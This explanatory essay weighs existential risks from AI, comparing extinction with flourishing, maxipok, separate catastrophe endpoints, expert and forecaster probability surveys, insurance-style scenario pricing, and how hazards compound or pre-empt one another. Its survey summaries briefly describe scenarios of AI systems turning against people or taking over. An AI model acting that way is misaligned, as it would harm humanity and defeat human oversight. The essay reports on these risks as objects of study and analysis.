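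MacAskill adds that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is probably less coordinated and wise than one that was never in danger. Its future is likely to be worse than average, so saving it is worth less than the value given by the simple calculation.

One reply is that nobody can close the whole gap in either case. A policy that made survival one percentage point more likely would add 0.001 to the value of the future. A policy that raised F by a tenth of a percentage point would add 0.0008, and it would be very hard to tell whether it had worked. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his argument, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. In the forum discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), he also accepts that preventing extinction attracts broader support. That support makes extinction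 easier to prevent, but also makes other people more likely to do the work anyway.

The estimate of 10% is also open to question. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper that shares much of MacAskill's outlook, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live free and very happy lives without war or environmental damage. Many people would think this almost as good as a future could be. The paper concedes that, by common-sense intuition, giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction could not be justified, however good the better future was. If such a society were the likely result of survival and had 80% of the best future's value, S and F would both be 80%. Removing all risk to survival would then be worth 0.16, the same as achieving the best feasible future.

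A low F would also change what counts as a loss. If humanity can expect only 10% of the best future's value, extinction destroys only that 10%, and a lock-in that guaranteed 60% of the best future's value would be a large improvement. But if lock-in destroyed 40% of whatever value the future would otherwise have had, and enfeeblement destroyed 10%, all three losses would be a tenth as large as in the original example, and their order would stay the same.

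With AI, survival is hard to separate from the quality of the future. In a forum *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that reducing existential risk from AI almost entirely means improving futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies. Intelligent machines would probably continue after a takeover, so what matters is what they would do. MacAskill also puts closely related hazards in different categories. He counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, but lists reducing the risk of human concentration of power as a way to improve Flourishing.

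### A world government that prevents extinction

The disagreement affects practical choices. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where following this rule would do harm. In this scenario, small terrorist groups can make weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. But this government would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable.

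The paper divides the effect of such a choice into two parts:

Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the world government, and K₀ and K₁ are the values of the future if humanity avoids it. In this example, the government raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 to 1 but lowers the value of the future from 1 to 0.95. The first change adds 0.01 to the future's expected value and the second subtracts 0.05, so forming the government lowers expected value by 0.04. Under Maxipok, humanity should form it anyway, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

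The paper accepts that maxipok would work well if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, but argues that they are not. For example, an immortal dictator might create a society anywhere between terrible and excellent, depending on what he wanted.

In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, one reader objects that a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good advice, not by whether it can ever fail. The reader suspects that most forms of lock-in with predictable long-term effects would leave less than 10% of the future's value. If so, they would be existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. Another reader points out that the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values should shape it.

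Both replies are reasonable, but they don't help much with a future that loses 5% or 40% of its value. Maxipok is a good enough guide for someone who believes that most lock-in is either harmless or disastrous, but anyone who thinks moderate losses are likely needs to estimate them.

### Three endpoints without a shared scale

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed treating human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment as separate kinds of existential catastrophe with no shared scale. They describe the state of the world by biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, and do not combine these into one score. A rich society whose people could no longer influence it would rate high on survival and capacity but very low on agency, while a few thousand free foragers would have agency but little capacity. By contrast, the single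 severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used with experts puts a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in on the same level.

The proposal also helps prevent mistakes in combining probabilities. Suppose people have a 90% chance of avoiding each of three endpoints. If the endpoints are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is about 73%. Otherwise it ranges from 70%, if no two ever happen together, to 90%, if all three always do. Assessors therefore have to explain how the endpoints are related before combining them.

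It must also include slow declines. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total risk as:

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E means reaching at least one of the endpoints, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused partly by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every endpoint if C happens. If C has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 80%, this route adds 2 percentage points to the risk of E. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose control without such a catastrophe, the total risk is 5%. An analyst who considered only wars and pandemics would miss more than half of that total.

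Despite these advantages, keeping the endpoints separate does not remove the need to compare them. A government that can make extinction less likely only by making disempowerment more likely must still decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Sienicki and Sienicki recognise that putting any number on existential loss requires explicit choices about values, and they leave those choices to whoever makes the assessment.

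### Choosing without a common scale

Suppose a leader is considering doing nothing, building refuges and stockpiling vaccines, or joining a powerful world government. Advisers estimate the chance of each endpoint, counting every possible future under only one of them:

| Policy | Extinction | Permanent collapse | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Refuges and vaccines | 0.8% | 1.5% | 5% |
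| World government | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% |

The leader doesn't need a common scale to rule out doing nothing. Refuges and vaccines make extinction and collapse less likely and disempowerment no more likely, so they are better than doing nothing unless they cost too much or the leader thinks survival would be bad. People with very different moral views could agree on this for different reasons.

Choosing between the refuges and the world government is harder. The world government would cut the combined chance of extinction and collapse by another 1.2 percentage points, but raise the chance of disempowerment by 4 points. If collapse is as bad as extinction, the world government is better only if disempowerment is less than 30% as bad as extinction. If collapse is half as bad, the threshold falls to about 24%. The leader only has to decide whether disempowerment falls above or below the threshold,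 not exactly how bad it is. Someone who expects the world government to treat people well and leave the future 90% as valuable would join it, while someone who expects people to live like farm animals would not.

A leader could instead set a limit on the chance of each outcome, such as refusing any policy that raises the chance of disempowerment above 6%. A limit is easier to explain to the public and harder for an adviser to argue away. But it hides a comparison between risks, because refusing a tiny increase in one may mean accepting a much larger increase in another.

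If the answer remains unclear, the leader can look for options that keep the choice open. Bostrom argues that people may be deeply confused about what makes a future good, so they should preserve and improve their ability to find out and change course. MacAskill similarly suggests aiming for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without deciding in advance what that future is. This reasoning counts against extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, since each would prevent people from correcting a mistake.

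*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major international treaties lapse unless governments renew them. The leader might accept a world government that needed fresh approval from every member country after 20 years. This would help only if members could actually let it lapse, which is doubtful if it controlled all the armies.

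## How likely do experts and forecasters think each hazard is?

To calculate an expected loss, a government needs a probability as well as a judgement of value. There have been no existential catastrophes from which to calculate that probability, so researchers ask people for estimates. Some surveys are of specialists in AI risk, and others are of superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting contests. The estimates can differ more than a hundredfold, partly because the surveys cover very different events.

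### The 2021 survey of scenarios

In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a survey of researchers' views on which kinds of AI catastrophe were most plausible. They approached 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divided 100% probability among five scenarios and "other".

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the five scenarios. Three involve misalignment: a superintelligent system suddenly appears and pursues goals nobody expected, many systems that had behaved well turn against people during a crisis, or systems chase measurable targets while everything people care about gets worse. In the fourth, AI leads countries into war with one another. In the fifth, people use AI to do something terrible, such as building a superweapon or making a dictatorship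 permanent.

The median share for each of these scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. But few respondents thought the scenarios equally likely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. People in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and technical researchers worried somewhat more about misalignment, but the difference was only about 15% against 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

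A scenario's estimated probability is its share of the risk multiplied by the estimated total risk. Respondents' estimates of that total ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. If the total is 10% and war accounts for 12% of it, the chance of an existential catastrophe through war is 1.2%. If the total is 0.1%, the chance is 0.012%.

The survey defined an AI catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Strictly, this includes a nuclear war that a helpful AI system would have prevented if anyone had built it. The survey also had no separate scenario for enfeeblement or eroded epistemics, so respondents worried about them had to choose "other" or fit them into one of the five listed scenarios. Still, the median respondent assigned 50% of the risk to the three misalignment scenarios combined,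 leaving about half for everything else.

### The Delphi study's estimates

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues estimated the chance of harm from each risk directly. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 risk categories in the MIT repository. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

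The panellists answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for the categories closest to the hazards discussed here. It also shows how many panellists named each category as a field of expertise. Most panellists named several.

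| Category | Nearest hazard | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Weaponisation and misalignment | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Weaponisation | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| AI misalignment | Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| False information | Eroded epistemics | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |
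| Overreliance and unsafe use | Enfeeblement | over 5% | 5–10% | 111 |
| Loss of human agency | Enfeeblement | over 5% | 5–10% | 127 |

The study found that all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, but only five stayed above 10%. Those five were the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimates for false information, overreliance and loss of human agency must therefore lie between 5% and 10%, so the table gives them as ranges.

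The estimate for misalignment was close to the one for power centralisation in both scenarios, so misalignment did not stand out from the other hazards. The order of the leading risks is uncertain. The 95% range was 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, so a different group of experts could easily have ranked power centralisation first.

The experts thought pragmatic mitigations would reduce every risk but that substantial danger would remain. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it. The estimates that fell most were among the highest to begin with. Saeri and colleagues say this could mean that those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them has already begun, or that a high estimate has further to fall.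 They described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law.

### What counted as catastrophic

An outcome could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study without coming close to an existential catastrophe, since a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, if an outcome could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic. So would a global breakdown of truth and trust, even if people later recovered from it. But an authoritarian takeover that was not locked in and did not end democracy worldwide counted as "severe", one level lower.

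The money threshold would be particularly easy to reach if experts added up losses over several years, as at least one seems to have done. Explaining a rating for discrimination, this expert argued that it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year with practical measures. Five years at that rate would come to $100 billion without any single disaster. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the survey pointed out that it was too low. Because "severe" losses still stopped at $10 billion, the change left no level for a loss of $50 billion.

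Experts estimated harm only for risks in their own fields, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of experts. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, and with mitigations they gave it the same 12% chance of catastrophe that others gave weapons and cyberattacks. They may have known something the rest of the panel did not, but people who choose to study a danger may also find it more alarming than others do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

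A separate question avoided this problem by having the whole panel pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance ranked 8th out of 24 risks on this question, but 20th by average severity. The study suggests that panel members may have been reacting to well-known risks outside their own fields, or worrying about harms that the severity scale did not capture.

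Both questions covered only the years to 2030. Enfeeblement severe enough to threaten self-government would probably take decades, so an expert could consider it very likely by 2070 and still give it a low score for 2030. A pathogen or a cyberattack could do all its damage within a week. The short period therefore biases the study's severity ranking towards sudden hazards. Value lock-in does not appear in the ranking because it was one of the outcomes on the severity scale, not one of the 24 risks.

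### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. An event counted as a catastrophe if more than 10% of the world's people died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

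According to the tournament's 2023 report, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The two groups' estimates did not converge after months of discussion. Saeri and colleagues report much lower estimates from such tournaments for the period to 2030, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%.

One way to choose between the two groups is to check their other predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts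 had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less weight, but not a strong one. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Participants with the best short-term records were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can also be wrong about whether it will kill people. The results do support relying on group forecasts, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

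The institute now runs a panel that answers new questions every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The panel used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, but asked separately about a world with slow AI progress, where AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and one with rapid progress, where it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-caused catastrophe:

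| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would increase the danger by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before that happened.

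The panel gave much higher odds for a smaller disaster. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next from military systems. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents. This order differs from the Delphi study's, probably because a faulty control system could easily kill 50 people but would seldom kill a million.

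The closest forecast for concentration of power is of how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries' democracies, currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected about two in 2040, but gave roughly a 25% chance of four or more if AI progress was rapid. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Countries can also stop being authoritarian, so the forecast is little evidence of whether any of the new regimes would be permanent.

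### Why the estimates are so far apart

The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The 2026 panel put the chance of any AI-caused catastrophe by then at 0.08% or 1%, depending on the speed of progress. The Delphi estimate is therefore between 21 and about 260 times as high.

Much of this difference comes from the definitions. The panel's threshold of a tenth of the world's population is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and the panel's definition excludes financial losses and tyranny. Published discussions often blur such distinctions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that both critics and proponents of the idea that AI poses an existential risk use terms like "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

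Estimates depend on the time horizon. On the 2026 panel, where the same people answered for several dates, the median expert's estimate for rapid progress was ten times as high for 2100 as for 2030. The choice of respondents matters about as much. In the tournament, experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did on the same question. The Delphi study had no superforecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than colleagues who ignore it.

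These factors do not fully explain the difference between the 2026 panel and the Delphi study. The panel's question about smaller disasters had the same $100 billion threshold as the Delphi study and a far lower threshold for deaths. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. That figure covers every way AI could cause such an event, yet it is lower than the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone.

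Some of the remaining gap may exist because Delphi experts added up losses over several years, whereas the panel was asked about a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the panel's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. Total losses over five years would then pass $100 billion, so a Delphi expert who added them up could rate ordinary fraud as catastrophic, although AI would be responsible for only part of the losses.

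Another difference is that the Delphi study reported averages and the panel reported medians. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5%, but the 80% answer pulls the average up to nearly 20%. The Delphi study's five levels may also have raised its estimates, because people who are unsure tend to spread their points across the options they are shown. An expert who divided 100 points evenly among the five levels would give a catastrophe 20%.

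It is also unclear which disasters people attribute to AI. The 2026 panel asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI. An attack using a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help might qualify, but a nuclear war that began after a president read a mistaken AI-written summary might not. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so widely involved that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others saw war and disease as separate dangers. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. A forecaster who leaves out indirect causes will underestimate several of the hazards that do not depend on misalignment.

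### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Many people doubt that such numbers are worth collecting. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists well-known estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk has said about 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

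There are good reasons for this doubt. Nobody has records of earlier AI catastrophes from which to estimate their likelihood, the way insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires. Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody will be able to correct a forecast of extinction after extinction happens. In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy did not help to show whose long-term estimates to trust. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies, and found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

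The main reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a programme costing $2 billion a year would halve the yearly chance of an attack that would do $10 trillion of damage. If a minister who cares only about expected cost rejects it, she is acting as if the yearly chance of the attack is below 1 in 2,500. If she believes the chance is really 1 in 100, she has made a mistake, and stating the probability makes that mistake easier to find. A 2026 conference session made a similar case for stating likelihoods and updating them as new information arrives (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

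People who reject numerical estimates often make comparisons that rely on rough probabilities. According to Scribner, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of AI, dismisses any p(doom) figure as a wild guess but adds that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A government deciding how to divide its money between the two dangers would need to know roughly how much less likely doom from AI is.

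The reply shows that people need estimates, but not that the existing ones are accurate enough to use. The minister does not need to know whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 5%, because the programme is worth buying either way. But if credible estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, she cannot decide from surveys alone. She would have to consider the reasons behind the estimates, or how much she would regret each mistake.

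By this standard, the surveys are most useful for large differences. The 2026 panel's experts thought a catastrophe at least five times as likely if AI progress speeds up, which is a good reason to prepare more urgently in that case. The Delphi study's estimates of 21.0% for weapons and 18.0% for power centralisation are too close to justify moving money from one to the other.

The surveys also provide only weak support for fixed limits on risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many official frameworks, such as those for dams. But they also say that 10% is only a convenient reference point, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. Experts who give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe have much less evidence than an engineer who can use cracks, water levels and the history of similar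 dams to estimate a 10% chance of a dam failing. It would still be reckless to ignore the experts' warning until better evidence arrives.

### Combining scenarios with insurance models

If the list of possible disasters is incomplete, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss some of the risk. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a deeper problem than the lack of data. Doctors testing a new medicine may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. Advanced AI could cause disasters that nobody has thought of, and forecasters can't assign probabilities to those.

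They propose having one group imagine disasters and another group price them. The proposal builds on a programme in which the American government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional terrorist attack. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the description was specific enough for insurers to work out which buildings they covered in the area, how long businesses would close and what injured workers' medical care would cost.

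For AI, an organisation such as a government agency or an insurer would first write a detailed account of an imagined catastrophe, including who did what and which actions could have prevented it. Experienced underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely it was over a given period and how much it would cost. They would also update their estimates for past disasters. The organisation would combine and publish the results, then start again with a new story. Each round would help people prepare for at least one disaster that had not been imagined before.

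The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. If a disaster happens once every 50 years on average and costs $200 billion on average, the expected loss is $4 billion a year. The chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 18%. The paper's fuller model adds a gradual trend with random ups and downs to represent losses that build up without a sudden event.

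An analyst who relied only on history would estimate zero expected loss from a kind of disaster that had never happened. If underwriters instead considered three separate scenarios and gave them yearly chances of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, the total would be about 1% a year. The true figure could be higher, because they would not have thought of every scenario. This method can also correct exaggerated fears. If a scenario requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 1 in 400 chance.

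Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent. This should help with the common error of finding a story more convincing because it is detailed, when each added detail makes it less probable. For example, an attack at one particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday is extremely unlikely, even if attacks on cities are a serious danger in general. The underwriters would therefore have to decide how many similar attacks each story represented, and their answer could change the estimate a thousandfold. The method makes this judgement easier to inspect but does not remove it.

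The method is also more useful for recoverable disasters that might lead to an existential catastrophe, such as a regional power failure or an attempted coup, than for the permanent loss itself. Underwriters know how to price a blackout or a closed port, but they have no comparable way to price a population's loss of self-government. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite and that further disasters can follow the first, whereas nobody would be left to insure after human extinction.

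## What changes when the hazards cause or pre-empt one another?

Adding the estimates for separate hazards to get the total risk from AI can give an impossible probability of more than 100%. In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new protections. Those 18 estimates add up to at least 180%.

### From eighteen estimates to one

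Suppose each of the 18 risks has a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one is about 85%. If they always happen together, the chance of at least one is only 10%. The 180% sum is the expected number of catastrophes, 1.8, which is the same in both cases.

These figures are only illustrative and concern catastrophes as the Delphi study defined them, not extinction. Saeri and colleagues did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

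The true figure probably lies between the two extremes, because many of the risks share causes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each risk has a 19% chance if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 85% to about 57%, while the chance of five or more rises from about 3% to 12%. For existential risk, the increase may matter more than the decrease, since a civilisation that could recover from one catastrophe might not recover from five.

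### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

A society can also suffer many smaller disruptions over several decades. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks. In a decisive risk, one abrupt event causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The paper's main example is a misaligned superintelligence, but an engineered disease that killed everyone would also qualify. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

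Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Forgeries have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs. Civilisation survives this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small errors in AI systems worsen in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

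Damage accumulates only if people cannot repair it fast enough. Suppose disruptions add 5 points of damage a year, people repair a tenth of the total each year, and society collapses at 70 points. The damage levels off at 50, where repairs equal new damage. If unemployment and distrust then halve the rate of repair, society collapses about ten years later. A sudden shock of 20 points could also cause a collapse when damage is at 50, although a less damaged society would absorb it.

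This explains how a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, perhaps leaving no healthy country to help the others, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody would ever rebuild.

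Chin's historical precedent for accumulated risk has the same limitation. Automated trading spread through financial markets for years before the Flash Crash of May 2010, when one large sell order set off a wave of computerised selling. The crash erased almost $1 trillion in market value, but prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely improbable.

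Accumulated damage is more likely to last if it produces something that can maintain itself. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, frightened citizens might accept a government that used the existing surveillance to restore order and then never gave up its emergency powers. That regime might outlast the blackout, which would end within months.

### How competition raises several risks at once

Competition between companies or states is better understood as a contributing factor than as a hazard, because it does harm by making other dangers more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could happen. A company rushing to beat its rivals may spend less on information security, letting someone malicious get hold of its AI system and use it in an attack. Rushing also leaves less time to learn how to control more capable systems. An arms race could also put more powerful and autonomous weapons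 into service, which would make any loss of control deadlier.

Even a company that recognises the danger will find these pressures hard to escape. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the burden itself, while the benefits go to society at large.

The Delphi study lists "competitive dynamics" among its 24 risks, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competition would cause that catastrophe through something else, such as a stolen system, a war or a loss of control. Adding the 16.6% to the estimates for weapons and misalignment would therefore count some of the same disasters twice.

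Preventing a shared cause can reduce risk more than eliminating any one hazard. Suppose three hazards each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without an AI race and a 3% chance with one, and the chance of a race is 50%. Each hazard then has a 2% chance overall. Preventing the race would cut each to 1%, reducing the total risk by about three percentage points, while eliminating one hazard would reduce it by about two.

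### From distrust to war

Damage to people's ability to tell what is true could help start a war as well as weaken the response to an epidemic. Imagine two rival countries where forged recordings have circulated for years and most people no longer believe official statements. Criminals cause a long blackout in one country, and a forged recording shows the other country's generals taking credit. Investigators correctly blame the criminals, but few people believe them. The president, afraid of looking weak, sends troops to the border. The other country mobilises its own troops in response, and a stray drone then sets off the fighting.

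Chin describes a similar sequence in which an AI race raises tension between countries until some minor event sets off a war. Almost any event could be the trigger, so preventing a particular one would do little to reduce the risk of war while the tension remained.

Much can depend on reliable information in a crisis. In October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a world war had begun. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. Waiting made sense because the officers could expect to trust those orders. They would have had less reason to wait if they had expected forged messages.

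The least certain step in the imagined chain is the one from public confusion to a government's decision. Governments have satellites, spies and private channels to their rivals, so a president may know the truth even if voters do not. Forgeries would be more dangerous if they also deceived the president's advisers, or if voters would punish the president for acting on the truth.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that distrust becomes severe, and that war has a 6% chance if it does and 2% if it does not. The overall chance of war is then 3.2%. Severe distrust accounts for 1.2 percentage points of this, because the chance of war would be 2% without it. A list that gave war 3.2% and eroded epistemics another 1.2% would count the wars caused by distrust twice.

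### When one catastrophe prevents another

Some catastrophes make others impossible. If an engineered disease kills everyone in 2035, nobody will be left to become dependent on machines by 2070. An early takeover by misaligned AI would prevent a human dictator from seizing the world.

Suppose a sudden hazard has a 10% chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years and, if humanity survives, a slow one has a 20% chance of permanently disempowering it. The slow hazard's overall probability is then 18%, because it can happen only in the 90% of cases where humanity survives the sudden one. The total risk is 28%. Eliminating the sudden hazard would lower the total to 20%, a reduction of 8 percentage points rather than 10, because humanity would later be disempowered in a fifth of the cases where it would otherwise have been wiped out. Forecasters therefore need to say whether their estimate for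 a slow hazard assumes that humanity survives long enough to face it.

A smaller catastrophe can also delay a larger one. A war that destroyed most of the world's chip factories might postpone advanced AI for decades. But the war could also leave survivors poorer, more suspicious of one another and more willing to accept a dictator, so the delay might not make them safer.

Under lock-in, a permanent world regime could deliberately prevent later disasters, because it would have no rival states to fight. People would lose their freedom, and how much protection they got in return would depend on how dangerous the future would otherwise be.

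### Why reducing one risk may buy little time

If the future is very dangerous, preventing one catastrophe may save people only for the next one. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this argument in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model assumes that every century is equally valuable, that each carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected number of centuries humanity will survive is then:

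(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of centuries humanity survives, which is four. If the risk is 10%, the expected number is nine.

Now suppose people halve the risk in this century only. If it falls from 20% to 10%, the expected number of centuries rises from 4 to 4.5. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the number rises from 49 to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century, because the later dangers would remain.

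The same reasoning applies when several hazards make up the total. Suppose engineered diseases contribute 5 percentage points of risk in every century, and people eliminate that risk for good. If other hazards contribute 15 points, humanity's expected survival rises from 4 centuries to about 5.7. If they contribute only 1 point, it rises from about 16 centuries to 99. Eliminating the same risk adds 50 times as many centuries when the other risks are low.

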